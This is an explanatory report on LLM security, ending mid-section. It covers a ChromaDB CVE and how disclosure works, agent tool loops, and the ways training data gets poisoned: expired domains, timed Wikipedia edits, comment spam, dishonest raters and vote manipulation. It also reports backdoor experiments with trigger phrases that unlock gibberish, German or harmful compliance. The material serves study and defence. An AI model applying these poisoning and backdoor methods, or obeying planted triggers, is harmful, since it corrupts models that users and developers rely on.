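# Training data poisoning and tool-use exploitation in applications built on large language models

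## How software flaws are named, scored and paid for, and how a language model application is built

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until it accurately predicts how the text in a very large body of writing continues. Companies then build chatbots, coding assistants and email helpers around the model. Attackers can misuse these applications without finding any mistake in the code. Training data poisoning means placing content in the material a model learns from, so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. Tool-use exploitation means getting a model that can act, for instance by sending email or running programs, to do so for the attacker's purposes. The attacker usually does this by planting instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.

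Security specialists give each software flaw a number, a type and a severity score. The vendor issues a repair, and sometimes somebody pays the person who found the flaw. This process was developed for conventional flaws, meaning defects in code or configuration that an engineer can locate, tie to particular product versions and patch. How far it applies to poisoned models and misdirected agents is disputed. That dispute is hard to follow without first seeing how the process handles a conventional flaw, such as one found in an AI product in 2026.

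### One flaw, from discovery to scanner

ChromaDB is an open-source database that many AI applications use to search text by meaning. It stores each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, so an application can find passages close in meaning to a question even if they share no words with it. A neural network called an embedding model computes these numbers. A request to create a collection of documents can specify the embedding model, which the server downloads from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can publish models. Some models include their own code, and the request can also include an option that lets this code run.

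Esteban Tonglet's *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (2026), a write-up for the AI security company HiddenLayer, showed that the server downloads the model and runs its code before checking whether the sender has logged in. The server then rejects the request, which looks to its owner like a failed call, but the sender already controls the server process and can reach its access keys and stored data.

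A vulnerability, such as the one Tonglet found, is a flaw in a particular product that lets someone do something its owner didn't intend to allow. A weakness is the general kind of mistake behind it, which may occur in thousands of unrelated products. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of the vulnerability, in this case a request that points to a model containing malicious code.

According to Tonglet, the server makes two errors that compound each other. It loads whatever model a client names, and it does so before the login check. If the login check came first, the server would still load whatever model a logged-in client named. A later entry in OSV, a free public database of flaws in open-source packages, supports this point. *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026) describes a related ChromaDB flaw that lets a logged-in user with permission to change a collection run code on the server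 in much the same way.

Researchers customarily report a flaw to the vendor privately first, so that it can be fixed before attackers learn of it, and publish after a set period whether or not a fix exists. HiddenLayer first wrote to Chroma, the company behind the database, on 17 February 2026. It tried other addresses a week later, went through an industry information-sharing body in March, and made a last attempt in April through all its earlier channels and social media. It received no reply and published on 18 May, ninety days after its first message. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* adds that an independent researcher claims to have reported the same flaw in November 2025 and also received no reply.

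Vendors of AI software often respond to reported flaws, though the same vendor may not respond consistently. *Chainlit AI Framework Flaws Enable Data Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes two flaws in Chainlit, a toolkit for building chatbots. Zafran Security reported them on 23 November 2025, and Chainlit fixed them in a release of 24 December. Version 0.17.1 of Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer, fixed a serious memory leak. However, two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater were still open when Striga published them after a ninety-day wait (*Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak*, The Hacker News, 2026).

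The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each published vulnerability one identifier, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. The programme authorises many organisations to issue these identifiers under its rules. One of them, HiddenLayer, issued CVE-2026-45829. According to a copy of the full record at Glexia (2026), HiddenLayer reserved the number on 13 May, published it on 18 May and credited Tonglet as the finder.

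The record also carries a type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. These types let people count and compare weaknesses, so a company that keeps producing the same one can retrain its programmers or change its tools. HiddenLayer filed the ChromaDB flaw under CWE-94, code injection. The software company Red Hat added a section to the same record and chose CWE-502 instead, which covers programs that turn stored data back into live objects without checking where the data came from. Both choices are defensible, since the attacker's code arrives packed inside something the server loads as a model. Counts by CWE type therefore depend somewhat on who classified each flaw.

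Severity comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that turns a set of standard judgements into a number from 0 to 10 so that administrators know what to repair first. This flaw was judged severe on all of them, because an attacker can strike over the network, needs no account or help from a user, and gains full power to read, alter or shut down the system. HiddenLayer, which found the flaw, scored it 10.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-45829 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, contained no independent assessment a day after publication, so it displayed HiddenLayer's score. Red Hat also reached 10 using an older version of the formula. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-311* (2026) gives 9.3 because it takes into account that a demonstration existed but no attacks were known. None of these scores measures financial loss, so a ChromaDB server full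 of test data gets the same 10.0 as one that holds an insurer's customer files.

The next stage is normally a patch, which Tonglet said would have to move the login check ahead of the model loading and strip the dangerous options from incoming requests. As far as the public databases show, no patch had been released by September 2026. pepy.tech's *chromadb*, a page of download statistics, listed version 1.5.9 of 5 May as the latest release, and OSV's advisory of 10 September on the related flaw still listed 1.5.9 as the last affected version. In the meantime, operators could restrict who can connect or switch to the server's Rust version, which does not have the flaw.

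Most organisations learn of a flaw from a scanner, a program that lists the software packages on their machines and compares names and version numbers with an advisory database. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026), for example, is an entry in a database that the company publishes alongside its own scanning service. The comparison takes little computation and works at scale, but it is crude. OSV lists the affected versions individually, up to 1.5.9, while the CVE record covers 1.0.0 and every later version. If Chroma released a new version without a repair, a scanner using OSV's list would not flag it until somebody updated the list.

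False alarms also happen. Red Hat says in *CVE-2026-45832*, on another ChromaDB flaw, that its AI products contain a vulnerable copy of ChromaDB but do not run the affected server as their default interface. The most quoted figure about CVE-2026-45829 also calls for caution. HiddenLayer found that 73% of the ChromaDB servers visible on the open internet ran version 1.0.0 or later, and SecurityWeek reported this as 73% of servers being affected. The true share is lower by an unknown amount, because the Rust server, which is not affected, has shipped under the same version numbers.

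### Who buys knowledge of a flaw

HiddenLayer reported Tonglet's finding to Chroma and published it after ninety days without a reply. The company sells protection for AI systems and presumably gained reputation from the disclosure. Other researchers earn money through bug bounties, in which vendors pay outsiders for reporting flaws in their products. The vendor announces in advance which products and kinds of flaw qualify. The researcher submits a description and a demonstration, and the vendor's staff repeat the demonstration, judge the flaw's severity, pay the researcher and write a repair. Platforms run bug bounties for vendors, and some pay for flaws in open-source projects that have no budget of their own. One platform, huntr, concentrates on AI and machine learning software. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) counted 1,497 public reports on huntr up to 5 October 2024 in *SoK*, a survey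 of flaws in language model software. Many of the reports include comments in which bug hunters, administrators and maintainers discuss the repair.

Exploit brokers buy working exploits for flaws that the vendor does not know about and resell them, largely to governments that want to break into phones and computers. An exploit loses most of its value once the vendor issues a patch and customers install it, so brokers also pay sellers to keep the flaw secret. Some spread the payment over months and stop if the flaw becomes known. Bounty buyers, who want the flaw fixed, ask sellers for much the same proof as brokers do: an exploit that someone else can reproduce against an identifiable product and version.

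### What a language model application consists of

ChromaDB is one of many components used with language models. Wang and colleagues group these components into data, model and application layers, but they are easier to follow in the order in which a model is built and then used. At each step, people outside the developer's control can contribute content.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The error is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* falls towards 0. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average error over trillions of tokens. Much of the text comes from the public web, so anyone who can publish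 a page, or edit one on a site that dataset builders copy, has some chance of contributing to it.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow requests. Fine-tuning improves this with more training of the same kind on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Developers write some of the examples, buy others from contractors, and take the rest from public collections or their customers' records. Instead of doing this work themselves, many companies download a model that a stranger has already fine-tuned. That person chose the fine-tuning data, and the companies usually cannot inspect it.

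Developers then train the model on scores. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model's weights to favour answers that the reward model rates highly. Reinforcement training more generally rewards the model for success at a task, and a program may do the scoring, for instance by checking whether repaired code passes its tests. Outsiders contribute to this training as hired raters, as users whose thumbs-up clicks the company collects, and through the web pages and code repositories that the model works on during its tasks.

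After training, the weights stay fixed, and an application uses the model. The software around the model, called the harness, builds the model's input, holds the passwords and permissions, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Wang and colleagues give LangChain and AutoGPT as examples of frameworks for this work, which chain together calls to a model. The harness is ordinary code and has ordinary bugs. Outsiders reach it mainly through add-on tools. Each tool the harness offers the model comes with a written description of what it does, and a third party may have written that description.

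A user might ask a small firm's email assistant to find unpaid invoices and remind the customers who owe them. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools into one sequence of tokens and sends it to the model. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, in this case the mail search and the search terms. The harness checks that the assistant is allowed to use the tool, runs the search, adds the text of the messages it found to the input, and calls the model again. The model may then call a tool to open an attachment or send a reminder, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call. A language model run in this kind of loop is called an agent.

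Anyone who knows the firm's address can add text to that input by sending an email. The author of a web page the agent opens can also add text, as can the author of a document that the harness fetches from a database like ChromaDB because it resembles the user's question. Markers in the input show which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give these parts different weight. But models only learn a tendency to respect the markers, and no component enforces them the way an operating system enforces file permissions. Attackers can also add text through conventional flaws such as CVE-2026-45829. Someone who used it to take over a ChromaDB server could rewrite the stored passages, and every application that consulted them would then feed the attacker's text to its model.

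### What the vulnerability lists have picked up so far

Wang and colleagues examined which of these parts the listed vulnerabilities came from. They gathered reports from CVE, GitHub, huntr and four security companies, labelled 597 of them by hand, and kept 529, all reported between January 2023 and October 2024 in 75 projects. The application layer had 50.3% of these, mostly in user interfaces and front-end programs. The model layer had 42.7%, with many more in software for logging and managing models than in training frameworks. The data layer had 7%, including eight flaws in vector databases, a category that includes ChromaDB.

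Most of the causes are familiar. Injection, where a program passes on unchecked text that a browser, database or server then runs as code, accounted for 133 flaws. Another 130 were path traversal, where a user can supply a file name that leads the program to files outside its intended folder. One product, lunary, let people removed from an organisation keep editing its material with their old login tokens. Fixes existed for 300 of the 529 flaws, though Wang and colleagues judged 8% of the patches ineffective.

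Twenty-eight of the injection flaws were a newer type in which a program acts on a model's output without checking it. For example, llama_index, a library that connects models to data, executed code that the model had written, so anyone who could influence the model's input could run commands on the server. Engineers can fix this by conventional means, either isolating the generated code or refusing to run it.

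The survey is weaker evidence about the two attacks that most concern AI applications. Wang and colleagues left out attacks on the model itself because they judged that earlier research had concentrated on those. The excluded attacks include backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. The category for plugins and external tools holds only four flaws, which may reflect the period studied more than the safety of tools, because agents with wide permissions became common after October 2024. About two thirds of the 597 candidates counted as huntr reports, so the distribution also partly reflects where bounty hunters chose to look.

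### Five questions to ask of any flaw

The ChromaDB case is a convenient baseline because the questions a vendor, buyer or insurer would ask about it have fairly definite answers.

1. Where is the flaw? In ChromaDB it is in two steps of one program that run in the wrong order, together with an option the program should have refused. A poisoned model has no such line of code to point to, and an agent that obeys a hostile email may be running on a harness that works as its designers intended.
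2. Who can reach it? Anyone who can connect to the Python server, which is why a firewall helps. For the other two classes the matching question is who can write something that the model will later learn from or read.
3. Can someone else reproduce it? Tonglet's request follows the same steps through the same code each time. A model's response to the same text can vary from one attempt to the next, and a backdoor stays hidden from anyone who does not have the trigger.
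4. What would fix it? Here, a small change to the code and a new release that operators can install.
5. Who bears the loss? Probably the companies that run the server and the people whose data it holds, since open-source licences usually disclaim liability. A firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model, connects it to somebody else's tools and sells the result to a customer makes this much harder to settle.

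## What training data poisoning is and how poisoned content gets into a training set

If *D* is the training data and *T* is everything the developer does to train on it, the finished weights are *θ* = *T*(*D*). The model's output depends on *θ* and the input *x*. An attacker who poisons a model changes *D*. The developer then trains as usual, and the attacker may never access the developer's computers or see the model.

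To count as poisoning, the change also has to be deliberate. Stale or badly labelled data can distort a model in much the same way, but Mondaq's *Poisoned At The Source*, a legal guide for Nigerian businesses, classes that as a data quality problem because the investigation and the legal questions differ when nobody intended harm.

### Stage, aim and access

Poisoning attacks vary in the stage of training they target, the attacker's goal and what the attacker can access. The stage largely determines who can carry out the attack. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining data and doesn't know the model's design, the rest of the data or the format in which the finished agent will receive instructions. They regard the later stages as mostly safe from outsiders because companies usually curate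 that data privately. That seems fair for strangers on the web, but it leaves out contractors and, where a developer trains on thumbs-up clicks, ordinary users.

A backdoor is the most precise aim. Hu and colleagues wrote documents stating, in ordinary prose, that a certain kind of file path calls for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. One document looked like a programmer's note about a routine repair. The later training stages contained no poison, yet the finished agent often ran the command when such a path came up. The choice of trigger affects how much access the attacker needs afterwards. The attacker has to place a rare string of characters somewhere the agent will read it, but a path containing a company's name will turn up on that company's machines anyway.

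Other attackers may want to change what a model tells all its users. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested this with short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, or Boeing over Airbus. An attacker may also want to make a model worse, in general or on chosen topics, for instance by teaching it to answer certain phrases with nonsense.

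### Buying a dataset's old web addresses

Hundreds of earlier papers had examined what poisoned data does once it is in a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could get it there without guessing which pages a developer will collect.

One poisoning attack exploits the way people distribute large image datasets. Maintainers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the images themselves, because copies of the images would take up too much space and raise too many copyright and privacy problems. Domain registrations often lapse, and anyone can then buy the domain. The buyer controls every image at the old addresses, though not the captions, and each later download of the dataset collects whatever the buyer puts there. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view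 poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different things at the same address.

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The same amount would have bought the same share of a similar dataset, COYO-700M. Even newly released datasets were vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains the day it came out, and those domains together cost less than $1,000.

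The attack only works if people still download these datasets, so the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests that arrived. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the addresses they held from that dataset and at least half of its requests were for those addresses. By this count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. They returned an error message to every request, so no dataset was harmed. All ten datasets held images, so the prices don't apply directly to text.

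### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

The other method targets text by timing malicious edits to Wikipedia. Model developers use copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes on a schedule, which was the 1st and 20th of each month for the English edition at the time of the study. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a badly timed edit would rarely reach a training set. But an edit that is present when the copying program reaches the article stays in that copy, even if a volunteer removes it from the site ten minutes later.

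An attacker therefore needs to know when the program will reach a given article. Several copying jobs run side by side, each working through its articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, and the whole process takes nearly a day. Wikipedia publishes the start time. The moment at which article *i* is due is then roughly

*t*ᵢ ≈ *t*₀ + (*t*ᵢ,prev − *t*₀,prev)

where *t*₀ is the start of the current run and the bracket is how long the previous run took to reach the same article. The predictions were mostly right to within about 30 minutes.

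An attacker has to edit an article before it is copied, but not so early that editors undo the change first. Carlini and colleagues combined the errors in their predictions of when articles would be copied with 18 months of records on how fast editors reverse changes. About 32% of those reversals took more than an hour. The researchers estimated that an attacker with the best timing could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive IP addresses to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

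### What dataset builders have changed since

Six of the ten image datasets now publish a cryptographic hash for each image, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Downloaders can then discard any image that no longer matches its hash. Carlini and colleagues also added this check as an option to the program used for about three quarters of the downloads they saw.

Checking hashes throws away a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others still online had probably only been resized or saved in another format. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day to give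 volunteers time to correct it. They estimated that a one-day wait would raise the share of vandalism removed in time from 50% to 90%.

A larger change is that Wikipedia now makes up much less of the data language models train on. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later collection. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset. Shares of words and of documents aren't strictly comparable, but the decline is clear enough. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, still describes Wikipedia as a "primary vulnerability vector" in its memorandum on data poisoning. That may be true for models in smaller languages, which rely more on Wikipedia.

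About 97% of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive stores the pages themselves, so buying a domain doesn't change existing copies. A poisoner must have the text online when the crawler visits, and the text must then pass the filters that developers use to discard most of what the crawler collects.

### Publishing in volume

Graf and colleagues measured how hard that is for somebody who posts comments on other people's websites. They searched 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then swapped existing comments for their own text in the saved pages, without posting anything on the live web, and ran the pages through the software that built Dolma 3. Extracting plain text from the page preserved 71.9% of the comments. Rules on length and repetition, a test for English and a quality score followed, and 5.5% of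 the pages passed all three. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

They assume the attacker needs 250 poisoned documents, a number from an earlier experiment. At this rate, that means trying to post on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. The figure may be too high, since it counts every page without a comment section as a failed attempt. If the attacker posted only where comments were open, about 4% of the comments would survive on the same numbers, so about 6,300 attempts would be enough.

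However, the researchers posted comments only on test copies of websites that they ran themselves, where the default settings let anyone comment. Real sites often have spam protection that isn't visible in a saved page, and commercial developers may filter differently. Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share, but an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%.

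The filters did little to single out hostile text. They assess the whole page, so a comment passes or fails with the article above it, and the sites' original comments survived only slightly more often than the hostile ones, at 7.2%. The form of the poison mattered more at a later step, when some developers use a language model to rewrite the collected text. Rewriting removed strings of nonsense but kept about two thirds of the false claims written as normal prose. Paid advertising failed completely as a route because adverts load through scripts, which Common Crawl doesn't run.

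### Joining the people who write and rate the data

An attacker could also poison a training set by taking a job producing training data. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) follows a writer who went to work for Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers and says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. She had an interview with an AI system, signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. Her tasks included writing model answers to sample questions. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client", which gives some protection because an attacker might not know whose model they were poisoning. The attacker would be paid for the work, as the advert that led her to Mercor offered $45 an hour and up.

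According to internal documents obtained by Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, some OpenAI projects use more than ten thousand contractors, and reviewers check for signs that contractors have used a chatbot, such as repetitive wording and very fast completion. Someone who patiently wrote bad answers by hand would show few of these signs. One person who had rated answers for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst one on purpose to sabotage the training, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of others were rating too.

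Research on poisoning through human feedback began in 2023. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) simulated dishonest raters by altering part of Anthropic's public human preference data, which planted a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers. *RLHFPoison* (2023) flipped selected rankings so that the model learned to write longer answers.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that an attacker may be able to poison training data as an ordinary user. Because a model's answers vary, a user can prompt it until it produces the desired falsehood, then vote that answer up and the others down. When the researchers trained a model on these votes, it repeated invented facts to other users. The same method made it more likely to write insecure code. The attack depends on a developer training on such votes without noticing the manipulation.

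Attackers could also poison training data by breaking into a company that supplies it. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, reports that a group called Lapsus$ claimed in March 2026 to have stolen four terabytes from Mercor. There is no sign that the intruders altered any training data, which would have required write access as well as read access.

### Attacks that resemble poisoning

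People call several attacks "poisoning" even though they don't change *D*. For example, the ChromaDB flaw described earlier let an attacker run code packaged with a model. The weights in such a package can be good, since the damage happens when the server loads the package, and ordinary security tools can look for the code.

An attacker can also edit the weights *θ* directly, for instance by downloading a public model, altering it and uploading it again under a plausible name. Mondaq's guide calls this model poisoning. The altered model may contain the same kind of backdoor that poisoned data would have produced, with the same consequences for a company that downloads it. But the attacker needs a copy of the weights, and anyone who has the original can compare the two files.

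A poisoned document in a retrieval database changes the model's input *x*. It has an effect only when the application fetches it, and it stops affecting answers once the operator deletes it. OWASP's *LLM03*, an entry in a widely used list of risks to language model applications, defines training data poisoning more broadly. Its definition includes the data used for embeddings, as well as cases where users accidentally feed confidential information into training, which involve no attacker.

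Agent memory looks more like training because it lasts. Many harnesses save notes at the end of a session and add them to the model's input in later sessions, so a planted note can misdirect an agent for weeks, but the operator can read the notes and erase them. These distinctions hold only until a developer trains the next model on records of the agent's work, which makes the planted note part of *D*. OWASP lists a version of this scenario.

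### Three borderline cases

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in bulk. In *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, a post for the research company CheckFirst, Nelly P. (2026) counted 15,046,455 articles published since June 2023 on 88 sites in 47 languages, with about 18,000 more added each day. The DFRLab, a research group, found around 40,000 of the network's English articles in Common Crawl. CheckFirst had earlier found more than 1,900 links to the sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia.

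Whether this is poisoning depends partly on intent, and the best evidence of intent concerns a different organisation from TigerWeb, the company in occupied Crimea that CheckFirst links to the Pravda network. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, reported on leaked plans by Russian influence operators. Головне в Україні's *Bloomberg*, a Ukrainian translation of the story, identifies them as the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions. One plan, aimed at Germany, called for 200,000 web pages and for "training" six AI platforms every month with edited articles.

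The effect on models is disputed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of questions and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly, from two countries, and found that 5% of 416 answers supported the false claims. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 8% of answers, nearly always in reply to narrow questions that reputable outlets hadn't covered. They attribute the results to this gap in coverage, but that doesn't rule out deliberate influence, since a propagandist trying to influence a model would do best on those topics.

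Newer tests don't settle whether the Pravda network has affected what models learn in training. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers, on topics chosen because they lacked mainstream coverage. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes a test by the German broadcaster NDR in which chatbots cited the network for 2 of 30 questions. A chatbot that cites a page has usually found it through a web search, so these results mostly concern the input *x*. Showing an effect on the weights *θ* would require turning search off and comparing models trained with and without the articles, which only the developer can do for a commercial model. The Pravda network is probably best described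 as attempted poisoning that has reached the raw crawl.

Artists who alter their images to spoil training are an easier case. They fit the definition because they intend the altered data to degrade the model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a tool called Nightshade, which makes changes that people barely notice but that interfere with what an image generator learns. The definition concerns how the model changes and leaves open who is in the wrong. Many people will feel that "attack" is the wrong word when an artist publishes their own picture and a company takes it without asking.

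Since the 1990s, Germans have joked online that the city of Bielefeld doesn't exist. If a model came to state this as fact, that would be contamination, because the jokers were writing for each other. It would be poisoning if someone posted the same joke ten thousand times to make future chatbots state it as fact. The text and the resulting weights could be identical in both cases, so a developer who found the joke in the training data couldn't tell which had happened without knowing who posted it and why.

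### Whether anyone has poisoned a commercial model

A documented case of poisoning would need evidence that someone planted the data on purpose, that a developer trained on it, and that a deployed model's behaviour changed as a result. No published case appears to meet all three conditions for a commercial language model. The rater who spoke anonymously to Cox said they had planted data on purpose, and a developer may have trained on it.

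The nearest historical incident is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and shut down 16 hours later, after hostile users got it to post offensive tweets. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites Tay as an example of data poisoning, but some of the worst tweets came from a feature that repeated users' words on request, which involves no training.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found a single match in one dataset, a domain that a speculator had bought to show adverts, and none in the other. Three years later the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, still described poisoning of web-scale data as "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". The absence of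 known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and Carlini and colleagues could run their search only because the datasets were public and they had earlier copies of the images, or at least numerical summaries of them, to compare. Most companies that sell language models don't publish their training data.

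## What experiments show about the amount of poison needed

Researchers study how much poison an attacker needs by training their own models and poisoning them on purpose. Earlier work on pretraining usually expressed the dose as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that share is 260 million tokens of poison, or about 155,000 documents at the average length in the experiment below. Training on more text gives developers some protection if an attacker needs a fixed share of the data. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, more text gives no protection and offers more places to plant them.

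### Seventy-two models and a gibberish backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, compared these possibilities by pretraining 72 models. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently, so the smallest model got 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times because results can vary between runs with the same settings.

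A model with the backdoor writes normally until a short trigger phrase appears, then produces gibberish. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, suggests that someone might put such a trigger on a website to make models useless whenever they retrieve its pages. The behaviour also suits an experiment because researchers can measure it in a freshly pretrained model, while many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

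The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th token in a text of *N* tokens, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ )

which is the exponential of the average prediction error that training tries to lower. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the two sets of continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text had visibly fallen apart by then.

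At every model size, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200, while 100 were too few to create a working backdoor. Anthropic's charts show that the backdoor at 250 documents was weakest in the smallest model, where perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 in the others. If dilution weakened the attack, the smallest model should have had the strongest backdoor, because poison made up the largest share of its data. The 7 and 13 billion parameter models both began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so 100 documents were probably only slightly too few.

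The share of poison in the largest corpus was tiny:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the smallest model the same documents made up 0.0035% of the data, about 22 times as much. (The average of 1,680 tokens is longer than the recipe suggests, probably because random text breaks into more pieces when the model's own software cuts it into tokens again.)

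Anthropic plays down the result's usefulness to attackers, arguing that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any particular page into a training set, and that one who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer.

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so for further tests the researchers resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from snapshots its developers had released from the middle of training. They mixed in poison to create a backdoor that switched the model from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Poison made up 0.1% to 5% of the added data, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had processed.

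Training software adjusts a model's weights after each batch of examples, and when more of a batch was poison, the model needed more poison overall. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. When they used batches made entirely of poison, the backdoor took about four batches of 1,024 examples each, or roughly 4,000 poisoned examples, far more than 250. It made no difference whether they did this a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway or near the end, so the number was steady across corpus sizes.

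### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

A dishonest contractor would poison fine-tuning data instead. To test this kind of attack, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless questions with normal answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions that ended in a trigger and had full answers. The resulting model refused harmful requests unless they included the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

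The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. With the German backdoor, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, mattered much more than dataset size. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

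The researchers also fitted equations to these results. For GPT-3.5-turbo, with *β* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*, the fit was

attack success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

Solving for *β* gives a number that grows extremely slowly, with log log *n*. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only about five poisoned ones, whatever success rate the attacker wants, or three or four by the equation for the Llama model. These fits are rough. The equation above gives about 32 poisoned examples for 80% success, fewer than the runs needed, and the researchers warn that small changes to the data produce different equations.

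The poisoned examples for the Llama model contained harmful answers, which a reviewer might spot. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, used no harmful answers. They added one trigger word to harmful questions and paired each question with the answer "Sure". They paired an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger with refusals, and ordinary instructions made up the rest.

When trained on more than about 50 poisoned examples, Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters began nearly every reply to a question containing the trigger word with "Sure", and in 60% to 80% of cases they went on to give a harmful answer. Without the trigger, the rate of harmful answers stayed below 15%. The threshold was about the same for datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and a common word such as "make" was as effective a trigger as "xylophone". GPT-3.5-turbo learned to reply "Sure" after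 a similar number of examples but wrote nothing after that word.

The poison seems to have taught the Llama models only to comply, and the harmful content must have come from what they had already learned. When Tan and colleagues removed harmful questions from the training data, the threshold rose to about 150 examples. The smaller Llama model then gave harmful answers to only about 20% of triggered questions, compared with 5% without the trigger. The exact percentages are uncertain because they tested each model on 100 questions and relied on a single automated judge. But the jump near 50 examples appeared in every combination of model and dataset size.

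### How a backdoor fades

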